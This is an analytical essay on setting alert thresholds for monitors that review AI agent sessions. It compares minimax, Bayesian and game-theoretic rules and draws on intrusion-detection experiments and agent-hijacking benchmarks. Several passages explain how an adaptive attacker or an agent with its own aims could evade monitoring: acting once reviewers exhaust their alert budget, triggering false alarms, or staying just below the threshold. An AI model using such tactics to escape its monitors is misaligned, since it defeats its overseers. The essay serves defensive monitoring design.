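| C | 0.60 | 0.060% | 0.60% | 5.7% |

An operator might decide, for example, that reviewers will stop paying attention unless at least one alert in 200 is real. It could then use B or C if p is 10⁻⁴, but only C if p is 10⁻⁵. If p is 10⁻⁶, none of the three meets the requirement. The plot doesn't include how much harm a missed attack does, so the operator can't use it to decide whether C's higher precision is worth losing B's extra detections. The plot also doesn't show which curve applies.

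## Choosing a threshold against the worst case

An operator that trusts no prior can choose the threshold with the smallest maximum expected loss across the possible attack rates. Statisticians call this the minimax threshold. To find it, the operator needs the two error rates, the loss from each type of error and a range for p, but not probabilities within that range.

### Balancing the two kinds of session

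For a given threshold, the expected cost is a straight line in p. The best achievable cost at each p is the lowest expected cost among five options: using A, B or C, flagging no sessions, or flagging every session. It is zero at p = 0, where flagging nothing does no harm, and at p = 1, where flagging everything produces only real alerts. It rises to a peak in between. Wang and Tang (2012) explain in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* that the best achievable cost is a concave function of the prior, so its graph is an arch, and the line for the rule that is best at some p is tangent to the arch there.

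A line that touches the arch to the left of its peak slopes upwards and ends above the peak at p = 1. One that touches it on the right ends above the peak at p = 0. Only a flat line resting on the peak never goes higher, so the minimax rule is the one with the flat line. The line is flat when

FPR·c_FA = (1−TPR)·c_miss

The left side is the expected cost of a harmless session and the right side is the expected cost of a session with an attack. When they are equal, the attack rate has no effect on the total. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets with a Small Number of Minority* (Choi and Seo, 2025) describes the same rule in Bayesian terms as the best rule for the least favourable prior, so a minimax operator acts as if certain that p was at the peak.

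In the running example, where a missed attack costs 10,000 times as much as a false alert, this leads to an absurd policy. Threshold A costs 0.05 units per harmless session and 500 per attack, so its line is steep, and the lines for B and C are steeper. Flagging everything costs 1 unit per harmless session and nothing per attack. To get a flat line, the operator has to flag 99.8% of sessions whatever their score and apply threshold A to the other 0.2%, chosen at random. That costs about 998,000 units a month at every attack rate, whereas C would cost 1,000 if nobody attacked. Reading every session would cost at most 1,000,000, so the monitor saves almost nothing.

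The peak is at p ≈ 1.9×10⁻³, or 1,900 attacks a month. Once attacks exceed that rate, the operator should have people review every session. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, the minimax operator prepares for the peak rate even if it has no reason to expect it.

### Limiting the range of attack rates

Suppose the operator says p is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. All three lines slope upwards, so each threshold costs the most at p = 10⁻⁴. The table gives monthly costs. Its last column shows the largest regret, which is the most the operator could lose by using that threshold instead of the best one for the true p.

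| Threshold | Cost at p = 10⁻⁶ | Cost at p = 10⁻⁴ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,500 | 100,000 | 45,500 |
| B | 12,000 | 210,000 | 110,000 |
| C | 5,000 | 401,000 | 301,000 |

A is the minimax threshold because its highest cost, 100,000, is the lowest of any threshold's. Choosing it is equivalent to assuming that p is at the top of the range and picking the best threshold for that value. Cárdenas and colleagues found the same for intrusion detectors. When the range of attack rates is narrow enough to exclude the peak, the worst case is always at one end of the range. In most practical cases it is the upper end, so the lower limit doesn't affect the decision.

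A also has the smallest maximum regret, at about 0.046 units per session, compared with 0.11 for B and 0.30 for C. But minimax regret is less pessimistic than minimax cost, because it also counts what the operator wastes if attacks are rare. With the lower limit fixed at 10⁻⁶, minimax cost favours A over B when the upper limit is above 2.7×10⁻⁵, minimax regret does so above 5.7×10⁻⁵, and averaging over a log-uniform prior does so above about 1.3×10⁻⁴. An operator whose upper limit is 4×10⁻⁵ would therefore choose A under minimax cost and B under the other two rules.

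The operator can reduce the largest regret further by choosing the threshold at random for each session. Using A 69% of the time and B 31% lowers it from 45,500 to about 33,700, with the same regret at both ends of the range. Few operators would want to explain to an auditor why chance decided whether a suspicious session was reviewed, but randomising becomes useful once attackers can study the policy.

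The costs can be uncertain too. Wang and Tang take a list of possible cost pairs, one cost for a false alarm and one for a miss, and look for the rule with the smallest worst cost over the list. A pair can be dropped if another pair is at least as high on both costs. So if the operator thinks a missed attack costs somewhere between 1,000 and 200,000 units, and a false alert costs 1, only the 200,000 matters. At p = 10⁻⁴, reviewing every session costs less than using A once a missed attack costs more than 190,000 units. Because the attack rate and the damage multiply, an operator that combines the highest credible figure for each could end up reading everything, even though it considers each figure unlikely and the combination more unlikely still.

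### Fixed alert budgets

Many operators avoid having to estimate the attack rate by setting the threshold according to how many alerts their reviewers can read. This is a version of the Neyman–Pearson approach, which maximises the detection rate within a fixed limit on the false alarm rate.

Suppose reviewers can read 2,000 alerts a month, which is about one person's full-time work at twelve an hour. The operator then has to use C, because A produces about 50,000 alerts a month and B about 10,000. The operator doesn't need to know p to see this, because nearly all alerts are false. Even if p rose from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, C's alerts would only increase from about 1,000 to 1,060.

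C leaves half the budget unused. The operator could use the rest on a random one in nine of the sessions that score between B and C, which would raise the detection rate from 60% to about 62%. A monitor with finer scores would have a threshold between B and C that did at least as well. Cárdenas (2006), in the thesis *Design and Evaluation of Decision Making Algorithms for Information Security*, notes that randomising between good points on an ROC curve can improve on any stretch where the curve dips below the straight line between them.

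Although the budget doesn't mention p or the costs, it does imply something about them. By the expected-cost rule, C is better than B only if

p·c_miss / c_FA < 0.045, approximately.

With the running example's costs, an operator that is content with C is acting as if p were below 4.5×10⁻⁶. If it believes that p is 10⁻⁵, it is acting as if a missed attack cost less than 4,500 units or a false alert cost more than 2.2. The false-alert cost is often the most useful of these figures. At p = 10⁻⁵, the operator should be willing to pay up to 2.2 units for each additional review, and at p = 10⁻⁴, up to 22. If it can hire reviewers for 1 unit per alert, its budget is too small by its own estimates.

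When a detector produces more alarms than people can handle, Cárdenas and colleagues suggest raising the cost assigned to a false alarm until the best operating point produces a manageable number. In their example, the ratio of the cost of a missed attack to that of a false alarm falls from about 59 to 10. If there are still too many alarms and the operator keeps raising the cost, the best policy is eventually to ignore the detector. They take that as a sign that the operator needs more staff or a better detector.

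A budget also limits what a minimax operator can achieve. Suppose the operator chooses A, and its reviewers read a random 2,000 of the 50,000 alerts. They would see only 4% of the alerts and 3.8% of all attacks, far worse than with C. If they read the highest scores first, the effective threshold is somewhere between B and C. Choosing A therefore makes sense only if the operator has enough staff to read the alerts.

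### The dispute over the worst case

Bayesians object that the worst case may not be credible. An operator that chooses A because p might be 10⁻⁴ is acting as if it were sure of 100 attacks a month. If that were true, C would catch about 60 of them in a month. Suppose reviewers read all of C's alerts for a month and find no attack. If the monitor catches real attacks as often as staged ones, the rule of three gives an upper bound on p of 3/(0.6×10⁶), or 5×10⁻⁶. The minimax calculation has no step for lowering the upper limit, so the operator has to lower it separately and needs some theory of evidence to decide by how much.

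They also point out that the range is a judgement. An upper limit of 10⁻⁴ leads to A, 2×10⁻⁵ to B and 4×10⁻⁶ to C. Someone who refuses to state a prior because the evidence is too thin must still use the same evidence to set an upper limit, and the whole decision then depends on that limit.

Defenders of worst-case rules reply that a precise prior assumes knowledge the operator doesn't have. An operator that has no idea where p lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ could use the log-uniform prior, which makes B best. It could equally well use a uniform prior over p, which has a mean of 5.05×10⁻⁵ and makes A best. Nothing the operator knows favours either prior, so the choice between A and B depends on a mathematical convention. With an upper limit, the assumption behind the decision is at least explicit, and a colleague who knows nothing about probability distributions can challenge it.

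The reply is a sound objection to a prior chosen for convenience, but it doesn't justify giving the top of the range all the weight. Cárdenas and colleagues concede that if the pessimistic scenario never happens, the operator may be running at a worse point than necessary. Cárdenas's thesis describes such choices, in the worst cases, as "pessimistic decisions based on risk aversion". In the running example, A costs 25,000 units a month more than B if p is really 10⁻⁵.

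### Rules between a prior and the worst case

In 1952 the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a compromise, now often called restricted Bayes. The operator caps the worst expected loss, then chooses the rule within that cap that has the lowest average loss under the operator's prior.

Under the log-uniform prior, B has the lowest average cost, at about 53,000 units a month, but its worst case is 210,000. If the operator caps the worst case at 150,000, it cannot use B alone. The best rule within the cap uses A on a random 55% or so of sessions and B on the rest, for an average of about 57,200. An operator that wants a single fixed threshold has to use A. Using A on more sessions adds about 70 units to the average for each 1,000 it takes off the worst case. Knowing this tradeoff may help an operator more than arguing about which principle is right.

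A second approach, gamma-minimax, replaces the single prior with a set of priors and chooses the rule with the lowest worst-case average loss across that set. It is easy to apply here because average loss rises with the prior's mean for all three thresholds, so the operator only has to find the highest mean in the set.

Suppose the operator is willing to say only that p lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, with a median of 10⁻⁵. The prior with the highest mean then puts half its probability at 10⁻⁵ and half at 10⁻⁴. Its mean is 5.5×10⁻⁵, so A is best. If the operator can add that there is at most a 10% chance of p exceeding 2×10⁻⁵, the highest possible mean falls to 2.3×10⁻⁵ and B is best. This one bound on the upper tail changes the decision, and the operator doesn't have to specify the rest of the distribution.

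The set can also represent doubt about a particular prior. Suppose the operator thinks there is a probability ε that its log-uniform prior is wrong, in which case p could have any distribution over the range. Its worst average cost is then (1−ε) times the average under the prior plus ε times the cost at p = 10⁻⁴. B remains the best fixed threshold only while ε is below about 6.6%. Few operators who chose a prior for lack of data would be 93% sure of it, so in this example fairly ordinary doubt leads to the same threshold as full minimax. If the upper limit on p were 5×10⁻⁵, ε would have to reach about 38% for that to happen.

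### When an attacker chooses the rate

The Bayesian objection is weaker when the attacker picks the attack rate, p, after learning the threshold. Data from past months is then poor evidence about p, because the attacker can change it at will. The attacker may also want the least favourable rate.

Cárdenas and colleagues modelled an intruder who knows the operator's estimate of p, the ROC curve, the operating point and the costs. The intruder can choose any attack rate within a given range, make up to a share β of its attacks undetectable, and make up to a share α of harmless events trigger alarms. At these limits, the detection rate falls from TPR to TPR·(1−β), and the false alarm rate rises from FPR to α + FPR·(1−α). The operator chooses the point on this degraded curve whose worst-case cost is lowest. The intruder represents a population of attackers whose average behaviour is as bad as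 the limits allow.

With β = 10% and α = 0.1%, A's detection rate drops from 95% to 85.5% and its false alarm rate rises slightly. At p = 10⁻⁴ its cost nearly doubles, from 100,000 to about 196,000 units a month, because it misses nearly three times as many attacks. A is still the minimax threshold, but the case for a low threshold is slightly weaker, since lowering it doesn't catch attacks that are invisible at every threshold. A real attacker would more likely aim just below the threshold in use, which the model does not represent. The paper also acknowledges that α and β are hard to estimate, so an operator who adopts this method has three unknown numbers instead of one.

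Their simplest example comes from wireless networks in which devices pass on each other's data packets. A selfish device may agree to forward packets and then drop them. A neighbouring device, called a watchdog, listens for each packet to be sent on and reports any it doesn't hear. Because of radio collisions and movement, it reports only 75% of dropped packets, and it also reports 50% of properly forwarded ones. The network's operator is running a trial to decide whether to keep the watchdogs, and the selfish devices act to cause as many errors as possible. Missed drops and false reports count equally.

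If the operator believes every report, the error rate is 0.5·(1−p) + 0.25·p, where p is the share of packets dropped. The selfish devices' best response is to drop nothing, which makes the watchdogs wrong half the time. If the operator ignores every report, the error rate is p, and the devices can raise it to 100% by dropping everything. If the operator instead believes each report with probability 4/5 and ignores it otherwise, it wrongly accuses a device over a forwarded packet with probability 4/5 × 0.5 = 2/5, and misses a dropped packet with probability 1 − 4/5 × 0.75 = 2/5. The error rate is therefore 2/5 whatever share of packets the devices drop.

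The devices can hold the operator to the same 2/5 error rate by dropping 2/5 of their packets. At that rate, believing the reports and ignoring them both produce errors 2/5 of the time, so the operator gains nothing by changing its rule. The two strategies form an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its own and the error rate is exactly 2/5. *Evaluation of Classifiers* (Cárdenas and Baras, 2006) uses the same numbers for a security operator who must decide whether to check the logs after an alarm. There, the operator commits to a rule first, and the attacker sets p knowing that rule.

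A random rule is better than any fixed one here because the attacker knows the rule but not the outcome of each draw. The balance falls at a moderate 2/5 because the two errors are equally bad. With the running example's 10,000 to 1 ratio, the same reasoning again leads to flagging nearly everything.

Operators of AI agents should be cautious about this example because of how its attackers behave. When the operator believes every report, the selfish devices do most damage by behaving perfectly, because their aim during the trial is to discredit the watchdogs. An outsider who wants to steal data gains nothing by behaving perfectly. Cárdenas and Baras separate attackers who want to maximise the operator's loss from those who pursue a goal of their own, such as avoiding detection. Minimax describes only the first kind. A textbook chapter, *Inspector Leadership*, raises a similar doubt about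 arms inspection. Both sides want to avoid false alarms, and the inspected party behaves legally in the vast majority of cases, so modelling the two as pure opponents is odd.

### Inspection games

In an inspection game, the inspected party has its own gains and losses, so the attack rate depends on the inspector's policy. These games go back to arms control, where Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, asked how to spread a limited number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban, any of which might be a violation. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey the field that grew out of this work, including cases where the inspected party can manipulate the data it reports.

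Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a general version of Dresher's problem. The smallest case has two periods, one inspection and one intended violation, and the violator gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it is caught. The inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second. A violation in the first period then succeeds with probability 2/3, for an expected gain of 1/3. Waiting also has an expected gain of 1/3, because there is a 1/3 chance that the inspector has already used its inspection and the second period is safe. No choice of timing gives the violator an expected gain above 1/3.

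The violation rate in this game depends on whether the inspector can commit itself in advance. Suppose the inspector's loss from a caught violation is half its loss from a successful one, because the agreement has still failed. If the two sides choose at the same time, in equilibrium the other side commits a violation in the first period with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is 2/3. If the inspector instead announces its inspection probability of 1/3 and uses a randomising device that the other side can verify, the other side acts legally as long as an inspection remains. The inspector's expected loss halves to 1/3, although it inspects just as often. This is called inspector leadership, and von Stengel credits the idea to a 1966 paper by Michael Maschler. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) extend it to inspections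 that can produce false alarms and find that the other side still acts legally under reasonable assumptions.

Once an inspector with a limited number of inspections has used the last one, the other side violates freely. A monthly alert budget has the same weakness. If reviewers work through alerts in order and stop at 2,000, an attacker who can tell they have stopped, or can trigger enough false alarms to make them stop, can act safely for the rest of the month. An operator can prevent this by spreading the reviews unpredictably over the month.

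*Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* (van Binsbergen and Marx, 2007) discusses an even simpler game. A firm pays a worker a wage w unless it catches the worker shirking. Working costs the worker g, and an inspection costs the firm h. In equilibrium, the firm inspects with probability g/w and the worker shirks with probability h/w. With a wage of 20, an effort cost of 4 and an inspection cost of 1, the firm inspects 20% of the time and the worker shirks 5% of the time. If the inspection cost doubles, shirking doubles to 10%, but the inspection rate stays at 20%. The violation rate therefore depends on the inspector's costs, and last year's estimate of it would be wrong as soon as those costs changed. If the firm can commit to inspecting slightly more than 20% of the time, the worker never shirks.

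The same logic can set an alert threshold. In *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003), Cavusoglu and Raghunathan compared firms that configure a detector using a fixed estimate of the attack probability with firms that allow for hackers responding to the configuration. The second group usually had lower costs, because a fixed estimate often made the detector too sensitive or not sensitive enough. When the two methods gave similar settings, the fixed estimate did as well or better. Their article *Configuration of Detection Software* (2004) applies the comparison to software that looks for dishonest users. In its model, fraud is worthwhile only if the detection rate is below the fraudster's gain divided by the penalty for being caught. The firm can therefore set the detection rate at that ratio without estimating an attack rate, and if it investigates every alert, nobody commits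 fraud.

Van Binsbergen and Marx corrected part of the proof and disputed the lesson drawn from it. They argued that a decision analyst can handle strategic opponents when one side moves first, by replacing the fixed attack probability with a prediction of how the other side will respond to each possible choice. They considered it a mistake to treat p as a constant, which a Bayesian need not do. This seems right for alert thresholds, where the operator normally moves first. In practice, as Cavusoglu and Raghunathan acknowledge, the method is difficult to use because it requires the attackers' gains and penalties, which are hard to estimate. They thought the attack probability was easier to obtain, but for AI agents neither is available.

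### Agents that adapt and agents that err

How far the worst-case argument applies depends on why agents do harm. An agent that deletes the wrong database because it misread an instruction would do so whatever the threshold was. Its error rate depends on the model, the tools and the work, and while those stay the same, the operator can treat it like a machine's failure rate. A prior that the operator updates with evidence suits this case better than minimax, which would sacrifice average performance to guard against an opponent who doesn't exist.

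An outsider who plants instructions chooses when and how often to attack, but may be impossible to deter. An anonymous outsider who is caught loses little more than the failed attempt. When the penalty is smaller than the gain, no detection rate removes the incentive to attack, and raising the rate only reduces the damage. A bounded worst case is reasonable here, with the upper limit set by how many sessions the outsider could reach. For an agent with its own aims, detection could lead its operator to retrain or withdraw it. That might deter the agent, but only if it knows about the monitoring and weighs the consequences. Otherwise, a committed policy has no effect on its behaviour.

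A real deployment may contain all of these. Suppose that ordinary errors cause one attack a month whatever the threshold, and that outsiders would launch 20 more unless the detection rate is at least two thirds, because being caught costs them one and a half times what they gain. The monthly costs are then:

| Threshold | Detection rate | Attacks a month | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 | 50,500 |
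| B | 0.80 | 1 | 12,000 |
| C | 0.60 | 21 | 85,000 |

B is clearly best. But an operator that has been using B sees only about one attack a month and would estimate p at 10⁻⁶. At that rate the expected-cost rule selects C, with a predicted cost of 5,000. If the operator switches, the outsiders start attacking and the cost rises to 85,000. More data collected at B would only have made the operator more confident in the wrong threshold, because B was deterring the outsiders the whole time.

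## Records from computer security: thresholds that were tuned and then used

The calculations so far assume that a threshold's detection rate and false alarm rate are the same in use as in testing. Cárdenas and colleagues ran a small experiment in which that assumption failed. They chose a threshold using two weeks of data, applied it to three other weeks and compared the costs. The experiment is better evidence of how easily a cost-minimising threshold fails on new data than of the value of planning for bad conditions, which they meant to show.

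### The buffer-length experiment

The data came from a test of intrusion detectors that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran in 1998 for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Cárdenas and colleagues used logs of every program execution on a computer running the Solaris operating system to look for buffer overflows. In these attacks, someone gives a program more input than it has memory set aside for. The excess overwrites other memory and can let the attacker take control. Their simple detector raised an alarm whenever the input to a program was longer than a threshold.

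The tuning weeks contained 81,108 executions and 13 attacks, an attack rate of 1.6×10⁻⁴. A missed attack cost 850 units and a false alarm 100. At a threshold of 773, the detector caught 10 of the 13 and raised no false alarms. At a threshold of 399, it caught all 13 but raised 23 false alarms, a rate of 2.83×10⁻⁴. By the slope rule, lowering the threshold was worthwhile if the slope of the ROC curve was above 735. The slope between these two points was about 815, so 399 was the better choice, with an expected cost of 0.0283 units per execution.

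The threshold of 399 only narrowly beat 773. The 23 false alarms at 399 cost 2,300 units in total, and the three missed attacks at 773 cost 2,550. The higher threshold would have had the lower cost if it had caught one more attack, or if the lower one had raised three more false alarms.

In the other three weeks, the threshold of 399 cost 0.0693 per execution, about two and a half times the cost estimated from the tuning data. Attacks were less than half as common in those weeks, at 7×10⁻⁵ per execution. At that rate, missing every attack would have cost 850 × 7×10⁻⁵ = 0.0595, so the operator would have done better to switch the detector off.

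Threshold 399 missed no attacks in the tuning weeks, so its entire cost came from false alarms, and its predicted cost stays at 0.0283 when attacks become rarer. Cárdenas and colleagues found the increase especially noticeable because they reasoned that a lower attack rate should have reduced the cost, which isn't quite right for this threshold. The lower rate does change which threshold is best. With the error rates from the tuning weeks, 773 has a lower predicted cost than 399 once p falls below about 1.4×10⁻⁴, and at 7×10⁻⁵ its predicted cost is 0.0137, less than half that of 399. Even if the error rates had not changed, the operator would therefore have chosen the wrong threshold, because its estimate of p was 2.3 times too high.

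But the error rates also changed, as Cárdenas and colleagues explain for the threshold of 773. In the other weeks, some ordinary programs, such as the search tools grep and find, ran with inputs longer than 773, which set off false alarms at both that threshold and 399. A larger share of the attacks also stayed below 773. The cost figure for 399 implies that its false alarm rate had risen to about 6.9×10⁻⁴ if it still caught every attack, and was about 10⁻⁴ if it caught none.

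### A threshold chosen under pessimistic assumptions

Cárdenas and colleagues then repeated the choice with their model of an adaptive intruder, raising both error rates before finding the threshold with the lowest predicted cost. They assumed that one in 10,000 harmless executions would raise a new false alarm and that 10% of attacks would become undetectable. They allowed the attack rate to be slightly lower than in the tuning weeks, but no higher. Under these assumptions, the best threshold had a predicted cost of 0.0519. Its actual cost in the other three weeks was 0.0273.

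The paper gives this threshold as 799 in one place and 773 in another. The correct value is almost certainly 773, because the paper only reports trying thresholds up to 780. It also gives the assumed rate of new false alarms as both 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, but only 10⁻⁴ leads to 0.0519.

The table compares the two thresholds with never raising an alarm. The paper reports four of these costs (0.0283, 0.0519, 0.0693 and 0.0273), and the rest can be calculated from its counts.

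| Threshold | Cost in tuning weeks | Cost under pessimistic assumptions | Tuning error rates with p = 7×10⁻⁵ | Actual cost in the other weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 399 | 0.0283 | 0.0520 | 0.0283 | 0.0693 |
| 773 | 0.0314 | 0.0519 | 0.0137 | 0.0273 |
| No alarms | 0.1362 | 0.1362 | 0.0595 | 0.0595 |

This result is only weak support for pessimistic planning, because the pessimistic assumptions barely distinguish between the two thresholds. Over all 81,108 executions, the predicted costs are about 4,216 units for 399 and 4,211 for 773, a difference of less than a twentieth of the cost of one false alarm. The assumed new false alarms add almost the same amount to both, so the choice depends on the assumed share of undetectable attacks. The method picks 773 if that share is above about 9.8%, and the paper assumed 10%. At 9%, it would have picked 399 again.

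The same assumptions imply a maximum cost of 0.0520 for threshold 399, but its actual cost was 0.0693. So the assumed limits on how much the error rates could worsen were too optimistic for 399 but not for 773, which the method happened to select. Knowing the true attack rate would have been enough to select 773, without any model of an intruder.

Cárdenas and colleagues say they used weeks 6 and 7 for tuning because the detector performed very well in them. Results picked for being good will usually look worse elsewhere, even if nothing has changed. The experiment shows that a threshold can perform very differently in two samples from the same simulated network. It doesn't show a threshold going out of date, because the three weeks of "operation" came before the tuning weeks.

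Thirteen attacks are also too few to measure a detection rate well. Catching 13 out of 13 is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true detection rate as low as 79%. A rate that low would by itself double the expected cost of 399. For 10 out of 13, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 95%. Cárdenas and colleagues acknowledge that tests of intrusion detectors include too few attacks for meaningful error bars, and they offer their intruder model partly as a substitute.

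### The simulated air base

Lincoln Laboratory had generated both the attacks and the harmless activity, because real intrusion data was too sensitive to share. It described the result as similar to the traffic of an Air Force base. McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), objected that nobody had shown that detectors would raise false alarms on this data as often as on real data. Real networks carry a lot of harmless traffic that looks odd, such as sudden floods of packets from badly written software, and he found no sign that the simulation included any. He considered validating the background data crucial and thought the false alarm results deserved little weight until someone had done it.

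The attack rate was also artificial. The testers inserted about 300 attacks into ten weeks of data, with numbers of the same order of magnitude in each of four categories, although in practice network probes were by far the most common. In the final test phase they aimed 45 attacks at a Solaris machine called Pascal, more than at any other machine, and the execution logs also came from Pascal. The figures of 1.6×10⁻⁴ and 7×10⁻⁵ therefore reflect the testers' schedule. McHugh argued that a detector tuned to such a mix can be trusted elsewhere only if the mix is realistic for that detector, which nobody had shown, or if each site has accurate data of its own for tuning, which he thought might be impossible.

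He concentrated on the network traffic and did not examine the Solaris logs in detail, so some of his criticisms do not apply directly to the buffer-length experiment. Cárdenas and colleagues knew of his critique and said they were using the data to illustrate a method that others could reproduce, not to prove that their detector was good. That is a reasonable use of the data, but it means that the costs in the table are weak evidence about any real network.

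McHugh also criticised Lincoln Laboratory for plotting detection rates against false alarms per day, which depend on how busy the network is. The simulated network seemed to carry a few tens of kilobits per second, whereas one university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. He estimated that the same detectors might raise ten to a hundred times as many false alarms a day on realistic traffic. An operator that sets a threshold to fit a daily alert budget has the same problem, because the threshold fits the budget only at the volume of activity the operator had when choosing it.

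The choice of unit can also mislead in the other direction. Cárdenas and colleagues warn against concluding that their crude length rule beats a more sophisticated detector that other researchers tested on the same data. The length rule raised more false alarms, and its false alarm rate was lower only because they divided by the executions of all programs, while the other study counted only executions of the four attacked programs.

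### Why published results flatter detectors

In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined why machine learning that looks good in intrusion detection research is hard to use on real networks. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) builds on their study, citing it for the point that real traffic is so diverse that an operator may be unable to reproduce an operating point picked from a test set's ROC curve. Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" in anomaly detection. The operator wants to find harmful activity, but the detector finds unusual activity, which can be harmless, as the long inputs to grep and find were.

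*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) later measured how much the design of a test can inflate the results of Android malware detectors. It re-tested two well-known detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. Researchers normally shuffle all the apps, train on most of them and test on the rest. The detector can then learn from apps that are newer than the ones in the test, and it has usually seen close relatives of the malware it has to find. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained the detectors only on apps from 2014 and tested them on later ones, the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, fell from 0.91 to 0.58 for one and from 0.83 to 0.32 for the other.

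In an extended version of the study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps and four years of later test data. The score fell from 0.85 to 0.47 for the first of those detectors and from 0.84 to 0.36 for a deep-learning detector that used the same kind of input. Deep learning had held up best over time in the original study but did worse than the older method in the extended one, although the researchers also reduced the number of features and tested over a longer period. A detector's robustness over time seems hard to predict from one dataset.

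The share of malware in the test matters just as much. Pendlebury and colleagues removed harmless apps from a test set until malware made up 90% of it instead of 10%. One version of a detector saw its F1 score rise from 0.30 to 0.96, although neither the detector nor the malware had changed. Both scores fit a detector that catches about 97% of malware but also flags about half of all harmless apps. That many false alarms would make it unusable for an app store, despite the excellent score on the altered test set.

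They propose three rules for a fair test. All the training data must be older than the test data. Harmless and malicious examples must come from the same period, since otherwise a detector can succeed by recognising, for example, which version of Android an app was written for. The share of malware in the test must be close to the share in actual use. The last rule is hard to follow without knowing that share, but it matters less when a test reports the false positive and false negative rates separately.

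Even these stricter tests are probably too easy. Both *TESSERACT* studies counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did. They excluded the apps in between, which made up 13% of the source collection in the original study and 9% in the extended one. An operator can't exclude ambiguous cases, which is why Arp and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, advise against removing uncertain examples from test data.

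Their own study checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors, with two reviewers for each paper, and found at least three of the errors in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data failed at least in part to represent the real problem, and 73% used information in training that would not have been available in practice. More than half had problems with their performance measures, and more than half tested only in the laboratory without properly discussing the limits of such tests.

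The reviewers found the base-rate fallacy fully present in only three of the 30 papers (10%), but 77% of the authors who responded to a survey agreed that it occurs frequently in security research. The two findings are largely compatible. The count of three is best read as a minimum, because the reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt and counted a poor choice of performance measure as a separate error. A paper could therefore report figures that hide low precision without being counted as an example of the fallacy. The surveyed authors were also judging the whole field, and only 49 of the 135 contacted replied.

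Another of the ten errors is choosing a threshold on the same data used to report its performance. Cárdenas and colleagues did this when they calculated their figure of 0.0283 on the same executions they had used to choose 399. Arp and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds on a separate validation set. This removes the advantage of hindsight, but a validation set from the same unrealistic source as the test set would have the same flaws.

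### What carries over to AI agents

The sizes of these declines do not carry over to agent monitors. Android malware detectors learn from past examples of malware, and malware authors change their code to escape them. Many agent monitors are general-purpose language models that read a record of an agent's work without special training on past attacks, so their performance may decline more slowly or in other ways. The Android tests also had about 10% malware, ten thousand times the attack rate in the running example.

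Operators of AI agents have complete records of their own agents' work, so they don't need to simulate harmless activity, as the researchers who used the DARPA data did. When attacks are rare, the share of sessions that raise an alert is almost equal to the false alarm rate. If a monitor is supposed to flag 1% of sessions and flags 3% after the agents get a new tool, the operator will see the increase within days, without labeling any sessions.

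The detection rate has no such check, and it usually comes from staged attacks, which can be misleading. Arp and colleagues re-examined recorded traffic from a simulated infection of household devices, on which an elaborate neural-network detector had performed well. All harmless traffic seemed to stop when the attack began. At a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, a simple rule that counted packets detected 99.6% of the malicious packets, compared with 88.2% for the neural network. The attack was so conspicuous that the test could not show whether either method would detect a real attack.

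They also found that a detector can learn where its examples came from. When the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malware from Chinese stores, one detector caught 96% of the malware. When both came from Google's store, it caught 85%. The web address of Google's store was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. Something similar could happen if testers stage attacks in a test environment and take harmless sessions from ordinary office work. A monitor might score the attacks highly because of artificial file names or unusually short tasks, and a threshold chosen on those scores would be too high for attacks in real sessions.

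Testing with only a few staged attacks can lead an operator to choose the wrong threshold, even if the attacks are realistic. In the running example with p = 10⁻⁵, threshold B is better than C only if it catches at least nine percentage points more attacks, and it actually catches 20 points more. But if testers stage only 13 attacks, as many as there were in the DARPA tuning weeks, B has to catch at least two more of them than C to look better. There is a 23% chance that it won't and that the operator will choose C. With about 70 staged attacks, that chance falls to around 1%, provided that they resemble real ones.

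## Experiments on detectors of misbehaving AI agents

Most published tests of agent monitors also use staged attacks, and they contain far more attacks than an operator would see in real use. Abbasi and colleagues checked eleven evaluations of systems that look for hijacked or abnormal agents. In the test sets that mixed harmful and harmless cases, between 16% and 86% of the cases were attacks or anomalies. None of the evaluations varied that share, six did not test on data from a second source, and only one tested attackers who adapt to the detector. The eleven came from a targeted search rather than a systematic review, so better evaluations may exist.

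A test set made up mostly of failures can make almost any detector look precise. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97% to 99% at spotting failed agent runs, but 144 of its 165 test runs were failures. A detector that flagged every run would have had a precision of 87%. The main threshold had a target false alarm rate of 10%. At that rate, even a detector that caught every failure would have a precision of only about 17% if 2% of runs were failures. The paper acknowledges this problem and recommends choosing the threshold by how many alerts a team can handle.

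### Benchmarks, detectors and thresholds

Abbasi and colleagues also ran their own experiments on two benchmarks. The first, *AgentDrift* (Pinjari, 2026), contains 12,536 synthetic sessions written by an open language model, covering email, banking, web, coding and medicine. In about 5,500 of them, planted instructions hijack the agent. Another 4,000 are ordinary sessions, and in 1,500 the agent resists the planted instructions. The remaining 1,500 are "hard negatives", which contain legitimate content that resembles an attack. Even the language model that Pinjari used to screen the data mistook them for attacks.

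The second benchmark, AgentDojo, has recordings of five commercial models doing office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, some with instructions planted in the tools' output. Abbasi and colleagues used 392 harmless sessions and 2,294 hijacked ones, 81% of which came from GPT-4o. Real models chose the actions, but researchers wrote the tasks and the attacks. The attackers in both benchmarks follow a fixed script and don't respond to the detector, so detection rates would probably be lower against real attackers.

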